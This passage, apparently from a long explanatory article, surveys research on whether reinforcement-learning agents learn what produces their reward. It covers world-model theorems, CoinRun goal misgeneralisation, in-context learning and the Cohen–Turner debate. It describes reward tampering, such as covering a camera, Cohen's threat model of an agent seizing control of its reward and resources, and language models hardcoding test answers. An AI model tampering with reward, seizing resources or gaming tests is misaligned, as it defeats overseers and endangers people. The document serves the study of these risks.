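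A more basic objection is that a trained agent may earn plenty of reward without pursuing it, as an agent trained on the game CoinRun shows. Cohen finds it hard to believe that a system could earn reward far better than any person in a wide range of settings without trying to. A system could do so in a narrow setting, but there Cohen sees little difference between saying that an agent wants to win at chess and saying that it is convinced its reward comes from winning. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour as long as no evidence can shake the conviction. If the conviction is merely strong, enough tests with different results would change the behaviour of an agent that believed its reward came from winning, but an agent that simply wanted to win would have no reason to change.

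The interviewers raised evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, much as training favours policies that earn reward, yet most people don't set out to have as many descendants as possible. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and can respond only to what has happened. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a world model, such as Dreamer, can train a policy on situations that have never occurred, including ones where the usual signs of success stop working.

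Such training can teach an agent about the camera only if the model correctly predicts the reward for covering it, and learned models tend to be least reliable about actions the agent has never taken. A model trained only on clear views of the box would have no evidence favoring the camera explanation. The agent would have to run a real test or reason from what it knew about cameras in general. People can easily predict what a covered camera will record without covering one. An agent that understood cameras equally well could probably do the same, which is the best reason to expect broad capability to bring knowledge of what produces reward.

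### Intervening in the reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process. An agent could tamper with the program that calculates the reward or with its inputs, for example by holding a paper in front of the camera. They call tampering an instrumental goal, meaning a way to get more reward, if the agent can tamper and doing so would increase the reward it observes. They leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to act on such a goal, and note that competence often comes before comprehension. Successful tampering would therefore not prove that an agent had an accurate explanation of its reward.

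Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent that met all their assumptions would take control of its reward and use every available resource to protect that control, leaving people without the energy they need to survive. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that safety tests are unlikely to reveal such tendencies in sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building these agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

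## A proof that agents with many goals must have a model of their environment

Cohen's argument from capability assumes that an agent can't act skilfully in an unfamiliar environment without forming good hypotheses about it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. If such an agent is reliable enough, anyone who knows how it would act can calculate how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The theorem derives an accurate model from good performance, which is the reverse of the simulation lemma.

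The theorem bears on an old dispute in AI about whether intelligent behavior requires a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that machines could behave intelligently without internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Model-free agents have since learned a wide range of tasks, so it seemed possible that a general agent would not need a model.

### Goals instead of rewards

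The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward function or a discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always observes the true state. It can also get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goal is to reach an acceptable state or take an acceptable action now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these can form a sequence that the agent has to complete in order, and the number of sub-goals is the sequence's depth. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

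Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to deal with a faulty machine. It can either repair the machine, which takes a series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes eight steps, the goal has a depth of at least eight. The robot does well if it picks the option more likely to work and carries it out competently.

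The theorem describes an agent's competence with two numbers, a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance of success.

The failure rate δ is therefore relative to the best possible policy. If that policy would succeed at a task 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

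In this theorem, a "world model" is a set of estimated transition probabilities with a limit on how far each can be from the true one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term for many things, including learned simulators and video generators.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose one step of the repair is to reset a circuit breaker, which works with probability p. To find out what the robot's behaviour implies about p, an observer offers it an either-or goal:

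- press button A, then try the reset ten times and succeed at most k times; or
- press button B, then try the reset ten times and succeed more than k times.

The buttons only commit the robot to one of the two options. It can always get back to the tripped breaker for another try, and there is no time limit, so its best chance of success depends only on p and k. If p is 0.3, the chances are as follows:

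| k | At most k successes (button A) | More than k successes (button B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot presses B when k is 0, 1 or 2, and A when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3 for p. The estimate is approximate because a perfect robot would switch at 3 for any p between about 0.26 and 0.35. More attempts would narrow this range.

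An imperfect robot can choose the worse button only when the two chances of success are close. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at 3, because pressing A at k = 2 would give it a 38% chance, and it needs at least 0.9 × 62% = 56%. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

The observer only needs to know which button the robot would press first, and never has to let it attempt the goal. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete set of estimated transition probabilities. The procedure works for any agent that meets the conditions, however the agent was built or trained.

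### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate for a transition with true probability P satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Maximum depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
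| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.007 |

Agents that succeed more often or can handle deeper goals must have more accurate models, much as Cohen and Hutter would expect. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. For example, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 needs about as accurate a model as an agent that achieves nine tenths of the best possible rate at depth 51. Over hundreds of attempts, a badly chosen option has almost no chance of working, so even a modest success rate rules out bad choices.

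The guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 51, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is twice that probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

A second theorem concerns myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its policy places no limit on any transition probability. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, for instance, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices give no information about them. When actions do differ, a myopic agent has to rank them well enough to pick the one most likely to achieve its goal, but it doesn't have to forecast the probability of success. It would pull a lever instead of pushing it whether the chances of success were 0.3 for pulling and 0.2 for pushing, or 0.9 and 0.8.

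### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five different states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For each amount of training, the researchers trained ten agents, questioned them about either-or goals and compared the resulting estimates with the true probabilities. The average errors for some of these tests were:

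| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

With more training, the agents could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them became more accurate. The researchers counted an agent as able to handle goals up to the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was at most 0.04. The models' error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ.

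However, these agents were model-based. The procedure recovered a model from their behaviour alone, without access to their estimates of the transition probabilities, but the experiment does not show that a model-free agent would contain a model. Most of the remaining error probably comes from errors in the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a standard error of 0.04. This would also explain why asking about goals deeper than 50 barely helped.

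### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

The original proof requires an agent that never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this condition but requires the agent's failure rate to be below 0.5. Otherwise the agent could choose between buttons A and B by tossing a coin, and achieve at least half the best possible chance of success on every such goal while revealing nothing about p. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to 0.19 at depth 51, and from 0.033 to 0.046 at depth 501.

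Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that can't observe the true state. Suppose every state looks the same to the maintenance robot. It can still achieve the either-or goals as well as possible by pressing the right button and then acting at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually have tried the reset ten times. The robot has to know p to choose the button, but it may never know where it is or whether it has succeeded. This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the robot observes, and everything looks the same, it can achieve them as well as possible without knowing any of the probabilities.

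The goals in the original proof are also complicated. Stating "at most three successes in ten tries" requires listing every possible order of successes and failures, and the two halves of the either-or goal contain 1,024 sequences in total. Cifuentes showed that two sequences are enough. If p = 0.3, for example, a perfect agent would aim for one success rather than four failures in a row (a probability of 0.3 against 0.24), but for three failures in a row rather than one success (0.34 against 0.3). Those two choices already place p between 0.28 and 0.32.

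*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits the agent's average failure rate instead of its failure rate on every goal. This is more realistic, but deeper goals no longer guarantee an accurate model. An agent that mistook a probability of 0.5 for 0.6 would choose wrongly whenever k was between 50% and 60% of the number of attempts. That is about one goal in ten, so its average failure rate would stay at about 0.1 or less however deep the goals were. The claim that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model therefore depends on the agent having some success at every goal.

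For agents that can't see the true state, Nayebi used bets on future observations. An agent's choice in an even bet shows only whether it treats an event as more or less likely than not, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. Recovering the probability requires a series of choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known odds. Nayebi also stresses that an agent needs to make only the distinctions its goals test.

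### The good regulator theorem and causal models

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." According to Richens and colleagues, this "good regulator theorem" shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed response as a model, and people often cite the theorem as proof that a successful controller needs one. But the response could be the same in every state. If a room stays at the right temperature as long as the heater is on, a switch taped in the "on" position is a good regulator, and it contains no information about how the room would respond to anything else.

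Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a more demanding result about agents that must cope with changes in their environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Under the theorem, an agent whose decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility, the number that measures how good a decision turned out to be.

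The utility in Richens and Everitt's theorem can be a reward, but they assume that the utility function is already known. The theorem recovers the causes of the things that the utility depends on, not the rule that turns those things into a number. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which excludes most reinforcement learning, although they expect that the proof could do without this assumption.

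An agent needs to know more to adapt to a changed environment than to achieve new goals in a fixed one. Suppose the number on Cohen's box and the number in the camera image always change together. The transition probabilities are then the same whether the box determines the image or the image determines the box, so an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which is true. But if someone might interfere with one of the numbers, or if one of the agent's own actions, such as covering the camera, could make them differ, the agent would need to know.

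### Agents with a single task

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one reward function to maximise, not thousands of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, regard the goals in the 2025 theorem as unnatural and ask what a policy reveals if it is the best one for a single reward function. They consider an environment with N states and m actions, and suppose that the observer knows the reward function but starts out considering all transition probabilities equally plausible. Learning the best policy then gives the observer exactly

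N log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. This is the number of bits needed to write the policy down as a list of one action per state.

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 46 bits. A full model contains 1,900 independent probabilities, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 possible results whose probabilities add up to 1. The policy therefore provides about one bit for every 41 probabilities. A perfect agent with one task must reflect something about its environment, but far too little to reconstruct it.

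Many agents fall between these extremes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that can reliably carry out a limited set of intentions, such as picking up a block, must have a partial model that covers them. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, planning with a partial model earned more reward than planning with a full one, because the search covered fewer actions. The simulator supplied the reward function, so the arm's model didn't have to predict it.

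### What the theorem implies about reward

Solving the Bellman equation requires both the transition probabilities P and the reward function R, and the 2025 theorem covers only P. An agent with an accurate model of its environment can plan for any reward function it is given, but it may not know which one its developers used in training.

The theorem's relevance to reward depends on what the states and goals include. Suppose a light on the machine shows whether it is working, and a sensor pointed at the light sets the maintenance robot's training score. If the states describe only the machine and the building, the theorem doesn't cover the score. The same is true of Cohen's chess agent, whose states are board positions and don't include the computer that records who won.

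Adding the score to the states isn't enough if none of the goals are about the score. Imagine two environments that differ only in that the score depends on the machine in one and on the light in the other, with the score affecting nothing else. For goals about the machine, the best policy in one environment is also the best in the other. However reliable the robot was, you couldn't tell from its choices which environment it was in, so its policy doesn't have to contain any information about what sets the score.

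The theorem does apply if the robot can also achieve goals about the score, such as getting a high score at most three times in ten with a lamp shining into the sensor. Its policy must then contain a good estimate of how likely the lamp is to produce a high score. Together with estimates for the robot's other actions, this would be knowledge of reward in the third sense, which is knowledge of what in the world sets the reward. But the premise is now so strong that the conclusion is hardly surprising, since a robot that reliably achieves goals involving a lamp and a sensor presumably knows what the lamp does to the sensor.

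Even if the reward process is part of the environment, as Cohen argues, the theorem implies that the agent knows about it only if the agent's abilities extend to that part. A robot could be excellent at repairs but unable to manipulate its sensor. The theorem also does not cover irreversible events, such as people permanently switching the agent off.

The theorem also does not show whether the agent uses the information in its policy, which matters because Cohen's warning is about an agent that acts on what it knows. A programmer who knew all the transition probabilities could write down the best first action for every either-or goal and give the robot the list. An observer could recover the probabilities from the robot's choices, but the robot would only be looking up answers. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. The Sokoban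 experiments provide stronger evidence of use, because altering the plans inside the network changed what the player did.

Richens and colleagues describe a variation that could help researchers investigate what an agent believes about its reward. It assumes that the agent has a model, possibly a wrong one, and that its choices are nearly the best according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. In principle, a researcher could ask the robot to choose between goals about its score and find out whether it expects the score to follow the machine or the light. This would work only for an agent that accepts new goals as instructions, so it would not work for the can-collecting robot or most game-playing programs.

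## CoinRun, where a skilled agent had not learned what was rewarded

Researchers can instead test a game-playing agent by moving whatever earns the reward and seeing where the agent goes. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is for taking the coin, which ends the level.

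The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, and usually ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. Similarly, an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

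Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which the agent keeps the skills it would need for the intended goal but competently pursues a different one. This differs from the more ordinary failure of an agent that falls into the first pit of every new level. The reward in CoinRun was also exactly what the designers intended, so the fault lay in what the agent learned from it.

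### How often the agent got the coin

An agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right without using the screen as input got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in view behind the agent.

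Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random spot in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. Agents trained with more of these levels ran past the coin less often in the test, and 2% was enough to prevent most of the failures. This is surprisingly few, because an agent that only ran right would have lost very little reward in training. At the rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, it would have missed the coin in about 41% of the levels with a random coin, which is 0.8% of all levels when 2% have a random coin.

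An expanded version of the paper, published in 2022, tested whether the agent knew that the coin was rewarded but went to the wall anyway. It examined the agent's value network, called the critic. Training adjusts the critic's output only to forecast reward, so any knowledge of what produces reward should appear there. Koch and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference.

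They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic's estimates depended on the wall.

### What a reward changes in the policy

The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is a policy-gradient method. Such methods make the actions an agent has just taken more probable if they led to high reward. In the simplest version, each parameter θ of the policy changes by

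η × G × ∂ ln π(a | s) / ∂θ,

where G is the return, η is the learning rate and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last factor measures how strongly θ affects that probability. PPO replaces G with an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic had forecast, and it limits the size of each change.

Suppose a policy chooses only between left and right and has two parameters, u and w. The probability of going right is

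π(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u + wc))),

where c is 0.5 if the coin is to the agent's right and −0.5 if it is to the left. A policy with a large u and a small w goes right whatever it sees, and one with a large w and a small u goes towards the coin. The value of c is small because a coin takes up only a little of the screen.

Both parameters start at 0, so the agent goes right half the time. If the coin is on the right and the agent goes right, it receives a return of 1, and the last factor in the update is 0.5 for u and 0.25 for w. With a learning rate of 0.4, u rises to 0.2 and w to 0.1. The probability of going right is now 56% with the coin on the right and 54% with the coin on the left, so a reward for reaching a coin on the right has also made the agent more likely to move away from a coin on the left.

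If the coin is on the right in every level, u grows twice as fast as w. The table starts when u is 4 and w is 2, and shows the effect of one level where the coin is on the left and the agent happens to go left and get it.

| | u | w | Goes right when the coin is on the right | Goes right when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always on the right | 4.00 | 2.00 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
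| After one reward on the left | 3.62 | 2.19 | 99.1% | 92.6% |

Training on enough levels like that would produce an agent that follows the coin. But at first the agent goes left less than 5% of the time, so it would learn nothing from most of the early levels.

The return changes u and w but is never an input to the policy. The CoinRun network likewise saw only the current frame of the game and had no memory, so it could not detect during the test that its usual rewards had stopped.

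An agent that can see its rewards may still ignore them. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and received its past rewards as part of its observations. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the right order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and collected one penalty after another. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

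### When few levels reveal the mistake

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains theoretically how rare the revealing levels can be before training fails to correct the agent. Suppose that pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward in a share α of the training levels and makes no difference in the rest, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α of average return. Training only finds a policy whose average return is within some margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may be one that pursues the wrong goal.

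They tested this with a simulated mouse that earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training levels, the cheese was in the top left corner. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach the mouse to prefer the cheese. Much longer training helped only slightly in that game.

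Ordinary training is slow to correct the mouse because it rarely includes levels where the mouse makes mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used methods that look for levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and train on those more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it is trained on more of those levels. They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret across all mixtures of levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, the policy also scores within ε of the best possible on every mixture.

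With these methods, revealing levels in 1% of the original mixture were enough in the corner game. The most advanced version made edited copies of difficult levels and calculated the best possible score for each level exactly. It worked well in all three games tested, even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing. But an algorithm usually has to estimate the best possible score from experience, and when this version had to do so, it performed worse than ordinary training in the third game, in which the mouse collected keys to open chests. The approach also requires levels that expose the mistake, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

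### Knowing about reward and valuing it

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to assume a trained agent will want reward. In the policy-gradient methods he was writing about, such as PPO, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the computations the robot uses to recognize trash and put it in the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to press buttons instead of putting trash in the bin.

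Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward. Turner argues that convergence theorems, like the one for Q-learning, don't show that training has to produce such an agent, because they require endless exploration that no agent in the real world could survive. Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects agents for high reward, it must produce agents that pursue reward. If the goal in every level is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, because it is defined to do so, but doubts that real training leads towards AIXI.

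Turner's argument is about what an agent values, and it can hold even if the agent knows exactly how its reward arises. The robot that avoids the button needs to know what the button does. Someone who disagreed with Cohen gave the similar example of a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuses it. CoinRun is evidence about what an agent knows, because the agent's critic failed to account for the coin when forecasting reward, and a forecast doesn't depend on what the agent values. An agent that lacked either the knowledge or the motive might never do what Cohen warns about.

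In December 2025, Turner argued that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and that reinforcement learning won't produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal. Language models often cheat at programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into the code. Turner regards this as exploiting a badly specified task, not pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner said the third claim would be refuted by a published case of a system that, without having been told or specifically trained to maximise reward, tampers with its reward and chooses reward over completing its tasks more than 70% of the time.

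But Turner withdrew one of the original arguments. In 2022, Turner had argued that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen, and that the agent already has other goals by the time it learns about reward. A language model, however, has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Knowing about reward doesn't make the model value it, but it does mean that training can strengthen thoughts about reward. This is one of the reasons Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than Turner did in 2022.

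### Replies to Turner

Cohen replied in 2022 that Turner's original argument shows that a trained agent may consider the intended explanation of its reward, such as the number on the box or the trash in the bin. In Cohen's view, the argument doesn't show that the agent will never consider other explanations, such as the camera or the button.

Cohen adds that the agent's ultimate motive makes no difference, because an agent that treats reward as evidence of what counts as success, and then pursues success, will behave like one that wants reward. Cohen argues that an agent that has to master unfamiliar video games could not do well otherwise. Turner pointed out that people mostly don't try to stimulate their own reward systems. Cohen replies that many human desires are innate, so people are weak evidence about agents that learn only from reward.

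This reply doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, which turned each image into an action and had stopped learning before the coin moved. It applies better to an agent that keeps learning from its rewards, but only if the agent treats those rewards as evidence, which the sphere-visiting agent did not do.

Other critics think that training itself will favour reward-seeking. No designer writes a perfect reward function, so some training situations will reward something other than the intended task. In those situations, a policy that does whatever it expects to be rewarded for will score higher than one that sticks to the task. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests that this argument has a limit, because training may not correct a policy for a difference that lowers its average reward by less than ε. The argument is stronger if the reward function has many faults or the agent is good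 at finding them.

Another reply is that researchers keep the algorithms that earn high reward and abandon the others, so the field as a whole is searching for ways to build reward maximisers, whatever a single training run produces. One commentator guessed that Dreamer, whose designers wanted high performance on many different tasks, would produce an agent better at finding cheese than the algorithm in the original maze experiment did. That may be right if researchers compare algorithms on varied tasks, but if they used only levels with the coin at the end, an algorithm that taught agents to find coins would score no better than one that taught them to run right.

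### Was it a lack of capability or a lack of data?

The main cause of the error in the original experiment was the training data. Since the coin was always at the end of the level, both explanations fitted every reward, and no learner could have told from the rewards which was correct. The network did learn about the coin when a few per cent of the levels had it elsewhere. So being better at ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't require more accurate knowledge of what is rewarded. Cohen and Hutter's claim holds up better if good performance must include levels where the coin has moved.

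When the training data fits more than one explanation of the reward, the network's own biases determine which one it learns. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. This would be a failure if the designers had wanted a gem collector, but nothing in the rewards had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

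In other cases, the training data showed what was rewarded and the agent still got it wrong. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 when a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but they destroyed monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but overvaluing shields had barely reduced its reward in short episodes. When the researchers lengthened the training episodes to 100 steps, the problem disappeared. Similarly, the mice needed revealing levels in 10% of their training, but other methods learned the right goal from far fewer, so a better learner would have learned more accurately what was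 rewarded from the same mixture of levels.

A more capable agent could also have done better in CoinRun without further rewards, by recognising that it didn't know which explanation was right. It could have run to the wall, noticed that the level had not ended as it always had before, and gone back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent of this kind using a proprietary method from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards, and the method then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another, a person looked at two images and picked the one that showed the intended goal.

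| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two reward functions | 65.42% |
| Uses the reward function that a person picked | 71.70% |

The person's choice provided one bit of information, which the rewards from 100,000 training levels had not contained.

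## Unfamiliar video games, where the agent must find out what scores

In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the agent received no rewards in the new CoinRun levels, so a person had to tell it that the coin mattered. An agent that can see its score could learn this on its own. Cohen used this possibility in a 2022 reply to people who, like Turner, doubted that training would produce agents that pursue reward.

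Cohen described a thought experiment in which an agent is put into one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each one 50 times. The agent can't know in advance what earns points. To do well, it has to think of possible explanations for what raises the score, test them against the score in the early plays, and act on the best one in the later plays. Cohen concluded that any successful policy must consider different explanations of where reward comes from and choose the actions it expects to earn the most.

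Suppose each new game has ten buttons, one of which scores a point when pressed, and each play is one press. Over 50 plays, an agent that ignores its score averages 5 points. An agent that tries the buttons in turn until one scores, then keeps pressing it, misses 4.5 times on average and so averages 45.5 points.

The argument works only if the agent must look at its score to learn which actions gain points. If a light always marked the right button, an agent could get all 50 points without looking at its score. Similarly, the agent that visited coloured spheres did well in training because its partner showed it the right order.

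The objectors answered that an agent could play new games the way people do, by starting with ideas about what counts as success and adjusting them to each game. Cohen replied that if the score measures success, then finding out what causes success and doing it is the same behaviour as finding out what causes reward and doing it. When a critic suggested that an agent might try to score points because it likes games or is competitive, Cohen similarly answered that we can predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, even if we don't know why he wanted to.

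But the two descriptions can imply different behaviour. Suppose a bug adds a million points every time the player pauses the game. An agent that treats the score as the final measure of success will keep pausing. A player with firm ideas about what the game is for may ignore the bug and carry on. They would behave identically in games without such bugs, but differently in the kind of situation Cohen warns about. Cohen's reply therefore holds only for agents that let the score override their earlier ideas.

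Cohen also expects an agent that has learned this strategy in games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. The argument from new games doesn't establish this prediction about how trained policies generalise.

### How a network learns with fixed weights

Most of the agents described so far would learn very little from fifty plays of a game. A network can learn faster through in-context learning, which changes its input without changing its weights.

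Thompson's cardboard box already worked this way. The procedure for choosing a treatment never changed, but the number of balls in the box did, so the same procedure led to different choices. A network can do the same if its input includes the rewards it has received:

next action = π(a₁, o₁, r₁, …, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ; θ)

The weights θ stay fixed during a game while the history grows, so training has to find weights that use the history well. In the ten-button game, an agent with a fixed preference for any button earns no more than 5 points on average, so training on many such games favours weights that make the next press depend on past rewards. CoinRun's training levels did not favour such weights, because the coin never moved.

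Groups led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang demonstrated this in 2016. They trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, on many different bandit problems, giving each network its previous action and reward as input. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on new bandit problems, where they did about as well as methods designed for such problems, such as Thompson sampling. Duan's group also tested their network in mazes, where it usually found the target faster on its second attempt at the same maze.

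*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The network has one output for the best policy and another for the values of actions in the current task. A world model trained beforehand condenses the agent's experience into a short prompt. The method outperformed earlier ones in a range of environments, especially when the recorded experience came from poor play. Because the network estimates values from the prompt, it learns to forecast reward as well as rank actions.

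### Whether language models learn from a score

These networks were trained specifically to learn from rewards in their input. Most language models were not, but they may have picked up the skill anyway. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers a question, receives a numerical score and tries again. Each new prompt contains all the model's previous answers and their scores. The answers improved as the prompt grew, and Song and colleagues concluded that language models can carry out a form of reinforcement learning without changing their weights.

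The improvement alone doesn't show that the model used the scores, because the earlier answers might have helped by themselves. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this on four benchmarks with six models. They reversed the rewards, replaced them with random numbers or removed them. In each case the models improved almost as much as they did with the original rewards, even when instructed to explore or to reason about the rewards.

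In the ten-button game, reversing the rewards would make the scoring button show 0 and all the others show 1. An agent that relied on those rewards would settle on a wrong button almost immediately and average 0.1 points instead of 45.5. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested can't have been learning much from their rewards.

They weren't learning much from the content of their earlier attempts either, since shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones. Something similar happens in ordinary in-context learning, where examples with wrong labels can help nearly as much as correct ones. Perhaps the examples indicate what sort of answer the task calls for, and the model can already produce that sort of answer.

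This considerably weakens the evidence from Song and colleagues. Language models may still be able to learn from rewards, because Kwon and colleagues studied the simplest arrangement, in which the model gets a raw list of attempts and scores. A model that writes down its explanations and tests them one at a time might do better. The feedback would also be more useful in a task where the model hadn't already learned what a good answer was.

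### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such tasks. François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as the third in a series of reasoning tests. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it has 135 original games, 110 of them private so that developers can't train on them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as pictures of keys.

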